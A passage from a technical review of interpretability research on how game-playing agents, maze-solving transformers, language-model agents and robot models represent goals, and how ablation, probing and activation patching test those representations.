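Similarly, zeroing channel 55 in the maze network barely affects the mouse, but subtracting the cheese vector from all the channels almost eliminates its pursuit of the cheese. The first experiment alone might have suggested that this layer's cheese signal was unimportant. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports the same problem in a language model, where removing one unit hardly changed predictions because training had spread each feature across many units. It recommends removing the direction that all those units share.

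*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes two ways in which a single ablation can miss a real cause. In overdetermination, parallel pathways are each enough to produce the effect. In preemption, one component produces the effect, and another would do so only if the first were missing. Preemption is easier to detect, because a researcher can remove the known component and look for others that have become important. Overdetermination may require a search over sets of components. This would be practical for the eleven cheese-tracking channels, which form only 2,047 possible sets.

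Later parts of a network can also compensate for what a researcher removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) with its output on other prompts. When that layer was in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the score of the model's preferred answer. Some of this compensation came from another attention layer, which contributed more to the score. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

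Ablating a component measures its total effect on the output, including how later components respond to its removal. Its direct effect is what it adds to the output while everything else stays fixed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give an example in which a component directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. They found such compensation in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from text to text. Perhaps 30% of it came from a normalisation step that rescales activations, and the maze network has no such step.

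Compensation can hide a circuit almost completely. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the task in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Removing the three main components that promote the correct name changed the model's preference for it by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup components compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. A completely dormant backup is indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues measure each component's effect before and after removing the main ones and look for those whose effect grows.

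Researchers disagree about whether these components really switch on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them oppose the main signal all along, so that removing the signal also removes the opposition. They varied the strength λ of a signal from +1 (its ordinary value) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and modelled another component's contribution as

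E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal. Of 81 components in four language models, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Suppose the signal adds 1.0 to an answer's score and an opposing component has γ = −0.2. Removing the signal then lowers the score by only 0.8, although nothing has taken over its job.

On this account, common kinds of ablation remove different amounts of the signal. Setting a component to zero may not set its signal to zero, and resampling replaces the signal with whatever the other input produced. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that zeroing and resampling gave completely conflicting results about the importance of the same neurons. An ablation that has no effect with one method may therefore have an effect with another.

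The cheese-tracking channels in the maze network are all in the same layer, so they cannot compensate for one another, and any compensation has to happen in later layers. The comparison with invisible buzzsaws suggests measuring what remains by removing the cheese signal from all eleven channels and comparing the mouse's behaviour with its behaviour in the same maze without cheese. If the mouse still heads for the cheese more often than it heads for that square when the cheese is absent, the other 117 channels must carry some of the signal.

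## Other game-playing and navigating networks

The maze network has only one kind of object to find, so its cheese-tracking channels could be specific to a simple task. Researchers have also intervened on agents that choose between several targets, plan routes for boxes, or receive the goal as a separate input. Most of these interventions changed behaviour as intended, though several changed the agent's route or its map of the maze but not its destination.

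### An agent with several targets

A study at the University of Cape Town examined an agent trained on Heist, another Procgen game. Its mazes contain up to three keys, a lock for each key, and a gem. The agent needs the blue, green, and red keys in that order, and has to open the locks before it can reach the gem. The network is a smaller version of the maze network, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. It trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of new levels.

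The researchers tested whether each target has its own channels. In each of four runs, they placed one object, a key or the gem, at the end of an arm in a T-shaped maze and recorded the network's activations while the agent made a fixed sequence of moves. Only the object changed between runs. For each channel, they averaged the activations over the whole grid and tracked the average from step to step. The same channels were active in all four runs, but at different levels. The four curves rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.931 in the last convolutional layer and 0.956 in an earlier one.

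The researchers conclude that the targets share channels and that the size of the activations indicates which target is current. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The walls and the agent's moves were identical in all four runs, which would make the curves similar even in a channel that responded to just one object. The gaps between the curves are more informative, although some may reflect only the objects' colours.

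Separate signals for the four objects could also be mixed in the same channels. To look for them, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a larger set. The features were shared between targets, as the channels were. The agent played about as well as before when the autoencoders' output replaced the original activations, so the autoencoders had lost little of the information it needed to play.

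Probes for the current target were 97% to 99% accurate in the later convolutional layers and 77% accurate in the second fully connected layer. Probes for the direction of the next move were most accurate in that fully connected layer, at 67%. The researchers infer that the network first identifies a target and then computes how to reach it. The evidence for the second stage is weak, because a direction probe was already 64% accurate in a convolutional layer.

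### Shifting every activation

Surprisingly, the researchers could change which object the agent went to first by adding the same number to every activation in the last convolutional layer. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm, the unedited agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. When they added 4.8, it went to the green key first in 94% of trials, and when they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key first in 52%.

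This edit is the same at every position in the grid, so it cannot specify a location. At most, it changes which object the agent heads for, and that object's location must come from the existing activity. Alternatively, the edit might only favour one direction of travel. The researchers varied where each object lay within its arm, but if each object always stayed in the same arm, a bias towards one direction would look the same as a change of target.

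They explain the switch to green by how activations change during a game. Average activations rise sharply each time the agent collects something, and in one channel the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive number may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. An offset of +4.8 is about two-fifths of the rise in that channel, so it is not extreme there.

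The explanation does not cover the negative offset, which should imitate an earlier stage and make the agent keep going for the blue key. The researchers are unsure why the agent goes for the red key instead. Offsets in other layers also had effects they could not predict. In an early layer, an offset of +0.30 was enough to send the agent to the red key first in 75% of trials. The agent went to the gem first in up to 50% of trials with an offset in the first layer, but only 3% with one in the last. These figures are the best results from a sweep over many offsets, so new trials at the chosen values would give a fairer estimate.

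### Setting regions to zero

Another of the study's edits concerns location. In the last convolutional layer, strongly negative values cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around that object move close to zero. The researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero without changing the maze. In every trial, the agent went to the object in the fourth arm.

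They then shuffled the objects between the arms. The agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whichever objects were in them, so the edit acts on a place, not a type of object. By discarding channels one at a time, they reduced the edit to 13 of the 32 channels and still kept the agent out of the zeroed arms every time. Leaving out one more channel lowered the success rate by up to 25%. The 13 channels are sufficient, but other sets might be too.

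The researchers describe the negative values both as marking regions worth visiting and as suppressing future objectives. The zeroing result favours the first description, because if the negative values had been holding the agent back from those arms, setting them to zero should have drawn it there.

This experiment removes signals without adding any. The agent goes to the fourth arm because the other three no longer attract it, much as the maze mouse heads for the corner after researchers subtract the cheese vector. Because every arm contained an object, it is also unclear whether the negative values mark goals or passages that are still worth exploring. Zeroing only the activations around an object, and separately only those along the passage leading to it, would help distinguish these possibilities.

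The researchers also tried to create a target by setting one channel to a chosen value at a single location in a maze with an object at the end of each of four arms. Many of these edits redirected the agent, and different ranges of values in the same channel drew it to different objects. But most successful values lay beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's ordinary activations. The researchers warn that such edits exploit structure in the network's weights and do not imitate its normal operation. They rely more on the zeroing experiment, because zero is within the normal range and close to what the network produces once the agent has cleared an area.

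The Heist agent is therefore evidence against assuming that every target has its own channels. The researchers suggest that networks with several goals may represent them differently from networks with one goal. But their network was also much smaller than the maze network, and having too few channels might have the same effect. Most of the results come from a single saved version of the network. Other versions also showed the pattern of negative regions, but the roles of individual channels drifted during training.

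### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two teams have studied agents that use a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with three convolutional layers that have memory. The agent runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. The layers' grids line up with the board, so each position in a channel corresponds to one square.

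*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. Under its definition, an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only the 32 activations at the square in question. These probes did far better than ones that received the board itself, and adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores information about what will happen at a square at that square's position in the grid. When the researchers made the agent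 wait for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded plans became more accurate from tick to tick.

To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues edited it. A probe has a vector w for each answer k, and they added it to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers designed levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Without an edit, the agent chooses the short route. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they used vectors from probes with random weights, scaled to a similar length.

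| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often on the agent's route. Their success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across five probes, so some of them must have worked in a large share of the levels. Disturbing the squares of the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it, regardless of what the vector represents. The edit to the box's route in the third layer provides the clearest evidence, because random vectors almost never succeeded there.

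### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a DRC agent's plan without probes by inspecting all 96 channels of its memory by eye. They identified 59 path channels. A high value at a square in one of these channels means that the agent, or a box, will move in a particular direction when it is on that square. Of the other 37 channels, eight hold the next move and eight hold the locations of objects, mostly the targets. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

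From the network's weights, they worked out how it builds a plan:

1. The first layers put high values in the path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other weights extend these fragments by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that continue a path in a straight line are larger than those that turn a corner, so a path mostly turns where it cannot go straight on.
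3. Obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend paths also carry these values back along a path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge.
4. When two directions compete at the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

Experiments that changed the weights support parts of this account. Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active instead of only one. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

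Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels' activations and counted how often the agent made the alternative move they had chosen, over 10,000 moves. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for edits based on a box-movement probe. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe. The researchers explain that the agent-movement channels have an effect only when the agent is not pushing a box. They think the probes did worse because the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

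Edits to the channels that hold the next move succeeded about 99% of the time, the highest rate in the study. However, these edits provide the least evidence about goals, because the channels come just before the output, like the "up" channel in the maze network. Changing them forces a move without affecting any longer-term aim.

### Why a plan differs from a goal location

A plan depends on the walls, the boxes and the agent's position as well as the goal's location. Suppose two boards have a target in the same square, but on the second board a wall blocks the direct route. A record of the target's location would be the same for both boards, so copying it from the second to the first should change nothing. Copying the plan instead would send the box on a needless detour. A plan should therefore fail the same-goal test, even if the network has represented the target perfectly.

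If an experimenter changes a network's record of the goal's location, the network should find its own way to the new place, but to change a plan, the experimenter has to supply at least part of the route. Bush and colleagues did this by marking squares to avoid and giving the direction of the first step. The agent then completed the new route and still put the boxes on the original targets. Either its information about the targets survived the edit, or it recovered that information from the board, which it receives again at every step.

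In these agents, the best candidates for a representation of the goal's location are the object channels, which hold object locations, and the path fragments that start at the targets. The success rates above concern neither. Taufeeque and colleagues did include the object channels in an ablation that erased what a set of channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%, and erasing the 37 other channels, which include the object channels, lowered it by 10.5%.

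The edit in the last case erased only stored values, and the network then recomputed the channels from its observation of the board. The targets never move and are always visible, so erasing their stored locations does little harm. The small drop therefore doesn't mean that the target's location is unimportant. Erasing a plan does more harm because a plan takes several ticks to build. A more direct test would move the high values in the object channels to an empty square and check whether a path starts to grow backwards from there.

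### A goal code that the designers built in

Five years before the maze paper, researchers at DeepMind redirected an agent by changing its representation of a goal. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) studied grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. They trained a network to track its position from its own movements, and about a quarter of the units in one layer came to resemble grid cells. A second network used that layer's activity to control an agent.

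The agent had to find an unmarked goal in a square arena. Each time it succeeded, it received a reward and reappeared at a random place. The control network received the position layer's current activity and also that layer's activity at the agent's last visit to the goal, which the researchers call the goal grid code. In principle, the difference between the two gives the direction and distance to the goal.

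After the agent reached the goal for the sixth time, the researchers replaced the goal code with activity recorded at a random place the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although nothing was there. Rats behave similarly in a water maze after an experimenter removes the platform they are looking for.

This is activation patching with a donor from the same episode, and it is an unusually clean test. The network itself produced the substituted values, and they replace the whole goal code, so no unedited part is left to conflict with them. The agent's circling also rules out that it had merely lost track of the original goal. The main weakness is that Banino and colleagues show example paths but give no success rate.

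Banino and colleagues also tested whether the grid-like units in the goal code mattered more than the others. In the paper's supplement, they report that the agent averaged 126.1 points per episode after they silenced the most grid-like 25% of units, compared with 152.5 after they silenced a random 25% and 151.7 after they silenced units that fired in irregular patches. Each visit to the goal earned ten points, so the agent made roughly two and a half fewer visits per episode without the grid-like units than without the others. The researchers had trained this agent with part of the goal code missing so that it would not fail completely, and they suggest that this is why the effect was modest.

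Mini and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were "the first to pinpoint internal goal representations in a trained policy network". Banino and colleagues had already made a trained agent head for a place they chose by changing its goal code. But they didn't have to search for that code, because they had designed the agent to store it and wired it into the control network. Mini and colleagues' maze network receives only a picture, and its design sets aside no place for the goal. Their claim is defensible if "pinpoint" means finding a representation that arose in training at a location the designers had not chosen.

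### Transformers that read a maze as text

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied maze-solving transformers, the kind of network used in language models. Each network is given a list of the connections between neighbouring squares, followed by the start and the target, rather than a picture of the maze, and outputs the path. The researchers examined two models, named Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes respectively.

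A semicolon follows each connection in the text, and each model's first layer gathers information about the connection at that semicolon. Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections. The model Terry has one feature per connection, while Stan combines a specific feature with a general one that is active at semicolons. This combination may explain why earlier attempts to edit such models with linear probes failed.

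The researchers then added connections inside the models by setting a connection's feature to a high value at every semicolon, and removed connections by setting the feature to zero. They tried each edit on 200 examples and counted it as successful if the model wrote the correct path for the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked. The removal failures are weak evidence about how Stan represents connections, because the mazes used to test removal had one more connection than Stan could handle even without an edit.

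These edits changed the model's map, since the target stayed the same while the routes to it changed. They complement the tests on goal locations because, if a network stores its map and its target separately, researchers should be able to edit one without changing the other. A corresponding edit to the target would replace whatever the model stores when it reads the target's square with what it stores for a different square. If the model then wrote a valid path to the second square through the same maze, it would be using a representation of the target that is independent of the map.

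### Agents that receive the goal as an input

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent learns to reach many goals and receives a description of the current goal as part of its input. Researchers have put much effort into improving these descriptions. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a description agents use.

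They described each goal g by its distances from a fixed set of landmarks a₁ to a_K:

φ(g) = [d(a₁, g), …, d(a_K, g)]

K was 256 in most of Sakib and colleagues' mazes. They computed these distances exactly, while other methods learn to estimate them. They also made versions with increasing noise, and one that gave each square a list of random numbers containing no information about distance. They trained separate agents on each version.

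In a large maze, agents trained with one of the two algorithms succeeded 30.0% of the time when exact distances described the goal, 32.2% with learned distances and 31.9% with random numbers, differences well within the margins of error. Adding the same kind of random code to the description of the agent's own position, instead of the goal's, raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points. Sakib and colleagues conclude that these agents get little from the goal's description beyond which goal it is. Exact distances did help in a few other comparisons, by 19.5 points in one of them.

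The researchers trained a new agent for each description, so the experiment shows what agents can learn from and does not test a circuit in a finished agent. It still matters for such tests because an agent can learn to treat a goal as a label, with no spatial relationship between the labels of neighbouring places. A researcher could retarget that agent by swapping one complete label for another. But a value halfway between two labels would not represent a place halfway between two goals, and there would be no equivalent to sliding the signal across a grid, which makes sense for the cheese-tracking channels.

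Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of agent in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. It practises reaching a single goal without any reward, and its goal signal changes meaning during training. The agent learns a vector ψ(s) for every situation s, including ψ(g) for the goal. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent acts as if its reward were ψ(s)ᵀψ(g), which measures how similar the two vectors are.

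This predicts that the agent will approach situations that resemble the goal in this sense, even if they are far from the goal, and avoid dissimilar ones, even if they are close to it. Bastankhah and colleagues report experiments that support both predictions. Before the agent has found the goal, training lowers the similarity of places it has searched without success, so a high value roughly means that the goal might be there. Once the agent has found the goal, training raises the similarity along the whole successful path, so a high value means that a place is on the way. An intervention that raised the similarity of one place could therefore attract the agent at both stages, even though a high value means something different in each.

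### Comparing the designs

The table lists the main interventions. For the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues, it gives the third-layer results for a box's route.

| System | Intervention | Control or comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heist agent | Add +4.8 to every activation in a layer | No offset | First choice moves from the blue key (93%) to the green key (94%) |
| Heist agent | Set regions of the grid to zero | Objects shuffled between arms | Agent avoids the zeroed regions in every trial |
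| Sokoban agent (Bush and colleagues) | Add probe vectors to block one route and start another | Random vectors of similar length | 80.6% take the new route, against 4.1% |
| Sokoban agent (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Edit box-movement channels | Edits based on a probe | 86.3% make the chosen move, against 82.5% |
| Arena agent (Banino and colleagues) | Replace the goal code with one from another place | Paths with the real goal code | Agent goes to the other place and circles it; no rate given |
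| Maze transformer Stan (Spies and colleagues) | Switch on a connection | Path without the edit | 35% write the path for the altered maze |
| Goal-conditioned agents (Sakib and colleagues) | Train with random goal codes | Train with exact distances | 31.9% success, against 30.0% |

As with the maze agent, researchers can often find activity that guides other agents and change their behaviour by editing it. The Heist and Sokoban agents also store information at positions that correspond to those in the image, as expected in convolutional networks. There is much less evidence that other agents have separate channels devoted to one target, and the Heist agent appears not to have them.

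None of the controls in the table is a same-goal swap, so none tests specificity. The arena agent would be well suited to such a swap because it visits the goal many times in an episode, often facing different ways, and the goal code includes units that respond to the direction it is facing. Researchers could replace the code from one visit with the code from another. If the agent's path stayed the same, the control network would be using the location in the code but not the direction.

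## Language-model agents on a grid

Unlike the maze network, a language model reads a maze as a string of symbols, so its activations have no picture-like layout to guide a search for the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for the goal's location in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with public weights. They decoded the location approximately, but most of their attempts to change the agent's move by patching activations failed.

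### The grid as text

The prompt contains the whole grid, with one symbol per square: # for a wall, an underscore for an open square, G for the goal and A for the agent. The researchers chose a format in which each square is exactly one token, the unit of text a language model processes, so every square has its own activations in every layer. The model writes some reasoning and then names one move (up, down, left or right).

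The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The goal's position evidently affects the agent's moves, although it sometimes moved toward keys that served no purpose too.

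### Rebuilding a map from activations

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the activations at three tokens that mark the end of the prompt and the start of the model's reply. These tokens are not part of the grid, so any information about the goal in their activations must have come from the grid tokens. A probe receives the activations h and the coordinates (x, y) of one square, and classifies that square as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. Repeating this for every square produces a map of the grid.

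A non-linear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11×11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The non-linear probe labelled the true goal square as a goal in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but its precision was poor because it gave the same label to several nearby squares. When the researchers kept only the most probable goal square, it was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

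They conclude that the model stores a coarse map in a non-linear form. The linear probe's low score is weak evidence that the form is non-linear. For any one set of activations, a linear probe of this design can give each label only to a single patch of squares without holes or dents (a convex patch). It could not correctly label the ring of walls around a grid even if the activations stored every wall linearly.

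The poor precision may also be partly due to how the probe was trained. Each grid has only one goal square, but the researchers repeated the rarer labels until all five were equally common, which encourages a probe to predict "goal" too often. The overall accuracy also needs a baseline. The outermost squares in the example grids are all wall, so a probe could label 40 of the 121 squares in an 11×11 grid correctly from their coordinates alone.

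The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model wrote its reasoning. In a follow-up, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, an overlapping team (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on a 9×9 grid with a locked door. Their probe placed the agent within one square of its true position in 95.5% of cases before the reasoning and 60.8% after it. The next move also became easier to decode. In the original study, the best probe's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. By the end of the reasoning, a record of the decision may be more useful to the model than a map.

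### Comparing the moves with the map

An agent with a mistaken map could make a move that is wrong on the true grid but right on its map. To look for this, Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers attribute many of the agent's failures to an inaccurate internal map.

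However, the agent's moves fit the true grid better than the decoded one, at about 87% averaged over the grid sizes. If the decoded map were the belief guiding the agent, the moves should fit that map better. The researchers suggest that picking a single square each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the decoded maps fit the moves better than the true grid did. But extra candidates make it easier for any move to count as optimal, so some improvement was inevitable.

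The 57.9% also has no chance level to compare it with. In an open room with the goal diagonally across from the agent, two of the four moves are optimal, so an arbitrary move has a good chance of fitting a wrong map. Maps with equally large errors in random places would be a fairer comparison.

Even a perfect fit between the decoded map and the model's moves would only be a correlation. The text of the grid determines both, so they could agree even if the model does not use the map to choose its moves.

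### Patching one layer, then all of them

The researchers tested whether the model uses this information by patching activations between pairs of 7×7 grids. The grids in each pair differed only in the position of the goal or the agent. No move was optimal in both grids, and the unpatched agent chose an optimal move in each. A patch that carried the relevant difference should therefore have changed the agent's move.

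They patched in both directions at four sites:

- all the grid tokens;
- only the tokens for the squares that had changed;
- the tokens just before the reasoning, where the probes had found the map;
- the corresponding tokens just after the reasoning.

Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the move in 456 runs, but patching all layers at once did. The paper's appendix describes the all-layer patches as always effective, while the main text limits the effect to the grid tokens and the token immediately before the action. In a control with pairs of grids that called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

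Zero successes in 456 runs is a clear result, but the runs cover twelve combinations of site and layer. If they were evenly divided, each combination had 38, and a true success rate of up to about 8% could still produce no successes in 38 attempts. The measure can also miss partial effects, because the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1 by the end of its reasoning, and a patch could weaken that preference considerably without reversing it.

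### Why the single-layer patches might fail

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many layers. This is plausible for the grid tokens, because attention can copy the goal's position from them to later tokens at every layer. A patch at layer 15 cannot change what was copied in earlier layers. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so a patch to the grid tokens at layer 23 leaves at most one layer in which its effect could reach the answer, and its failure is unsurprising. The failure at layer 7 is more surprising, because most of the model's layers come after it.

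Alternatively, the researchers may have patched the wrong tokens. While it reasons, the model can reread the grid, so it doesn't need the summary at the end of the prompt. When the patched tokens come after the reasoning, the text before them still supports the old move.

Alternatively, the probes may have found information that the model doesn't use. If, as the main text reports, the all-layer patches worked only at the grid tokens and the last token before the action, then replacing everything stored at the tokens where the probes had found the map had no effect. The map being spread over several layers can't explain this, because the patches covered every layer. Either the model doesn't use this copy of the map, or it has other copies that are enough on their own.

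Patching a single layer can work in language models. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes a small model trained on paths through grids. Copying activations from a donor run at a direction word, in the first layer only, made the model predict a step in the donor's direction in 97.4% of trials. That patch changes only one step, but a patch to a goal should change the whole route.

### Why patching every layer proves little

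The success of the all-layer patches provides almost no evidence about a circuit. Let H(x) be the activations at the tokens of grid x across all layers, and let t be the text that follows the grid. The instructions before the grid are always the same, and later tokens can access the grid only through H(x). The probability of action a is therefore some function p(a | H(x), t).

Replacing H(x) with H(x′) gives p(a | H(x′), t), which is exactly what the model would compute if the experimenter had typed grid x′ into the prompt. The researchers had already checked that the agent makes a different move on x′, so the patch only confirms that the model reads the grid. The control for this patch was almost certain to succeed for the same reason, since the agent had made the same kind of move on both grids in the control.

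Patching the last token before the action is uninformative for a different reason. The model computes the action probabilities from that token's final activations, so copying them transfers the choice of action directly, much as editing the next-move channels forces a move in the Sokoban agent.

The useful experiments patch the grid tokens in more than one layer but not in all of them. A researcher could patch the first four layers, then the first eight, and so on, to find where information about the goal's position reaches the later tokens. They could then apply the same-goal test to those tokens, using donor grids with different walls.

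### Changing the reasoning instead

Okcu and colleagues found that the written reasoning strongly influences the move. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, then forced the model to answer. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the transplanted reasoning, depending on how much they transplanted, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that went with the prompt.

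The researchers could often change the model's preferred move by adding a single sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. Even when the model had given its first choice a probability of at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Across all cases, a neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

Their edits to activations did much worse. They intervened on the last twelve tokens of reasoning, where a probe could predict how settled the model's choice of move was. Adding a steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal length. Replacing all of one layer's activations at those tokens with activations from a donor run produced the donor run's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

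Okcu and colleagues warn that the model may still use the information despite these failures. Another reason for caution is that the probe measured how decided the model was, while the edits tried to change which move it chose, and a network could store the two separately.

None of these interventions moved the goal. The transplanted sentences mostly influence the choice of move, and a model can follow a sentence recommending "left" without representing a destination. A more direct test would change only the goal's coordinates in the model's reasoning and check whether the model works out a route to the new square.

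### Robots that reach for an object

Interventions on spatial targets have gone further in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Many join a vision-language model to a second network, the action expert, that generates the movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) made early edits that controlled properties such as speed and direction. Researchers have since tried to separate the target's location from the object's identity.

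The best-controlled experiment is in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), which covers the models π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The researchers placed each of 13 pairs of household objects in two layouts that swapped the objects' positions, and told the robot to pick up one of the two. If V is the layout and S the requested object, the target's location is G = V(S). They patched from donors that changed two of these variables and kept the third fixed.

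| Donor | If the patch carries the layout | If it carries the requested object | If it carries the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other object, layout exchanged (target in the same place) | Reach changes | Reach changes | Reach stays the same |
| Other object, same layout | Reach stays the same | Reach changes | Reach changes |
| Same object, layout exchanged | Reach changes | Reach stays the same | Reach changes |

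The top row is a same-goal swap, the test that the studies of other game-playing agents lacked. To measure the effect, the researchers compared three paths of the arm: the original τₒ, the patched τₚ, and a reference τᵣ in which the robot reaches for the other object in the original scene. The score is

E = ⟨τₚ − τₒ, τᵣ − τₒ⟩ / ‖τᵣ − τₒ‖²

which is 0 if the patch does not move the path towards the reference and 1 if it moves it all the way.

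Patching the action expert's input from the vision-language model gave the pattern expected if that input represents location. When the target was in the same place in both runs, the absolute value of E never exceeded 0.022. When the target's place changed, patching three neighbouring layers gave a peak E of about 0.7 in MolmoBot and π0.5 and over 0.4 in MolmoAct2. Patches inside the vision-language model showed that in early layers the image tokens carry the layout and the noun in the instruction carries the requested object, while in later layers text tokens carry the target's location. With the same instruction in both runs, patching four text tokens in one layer of MolmoAct2 had 89% of the effect of patching all the text tokens in that layer.

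This is stronger evidence than the language-model studies offer, because the patch redirects the arm when the target locations differ and has no effect when they are the same. But there were only two locations, so the signal might encode only "left" or "right". The arm also started from the same position in both runs of each comparison, so the experiment, as with units A and B in the corridor, cannot distinguish the target's location from its direction relative to the arm. The researchers acknowledge that the signal may be a plan for the movement rather than a coordinate. They patched only the first moment of each task.

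### Replaying a movement

An experiment with a real arm produced a more dramatic result, but one that is harder to interpret. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot model's activations during one task and wrote them into the action expert at every step of another. In simulation, the movements of π0.5 then resembled the recorded task more than the requested one 99.6% of the time, compared with only 52.1% for a model called SmolVLA.

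On the real arm, the injected activations made π0.5 carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size had this effect in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 trials. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it was during the recording. With the injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there. Without it, the arm went to the object.

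Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that the action expert holds a movement tied to fixed coordinates. The arm went to the object's old location after the object was moved, which rules out an instruction like "go to the plushie, wherever it is". But the injection replaced activity at every position that generates movement, in two late layers and at every step, so it may have replayed stored motor commands, which would also send the arm to the old location. To test for a goal signal, researchers could start the arm somewhere else and check whether it finds a new path to the recorded location.

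### Decoding a target that the robot ignores

Robot models can also fail, in ordinary behaviour, to act on a goal that probes can decode. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept a familiar scene unchanged but asked for a different object in plain view. Across four models in simulation, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13.0%, even though probes could accurately recover the requested object from the models' activations.

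This probably happens for a reason similar to why the maze mouse is drawn to the corner. Robot datasets often pair a scene with a single target, so a model can learn to act on the scene and mostly ignore the object's name.

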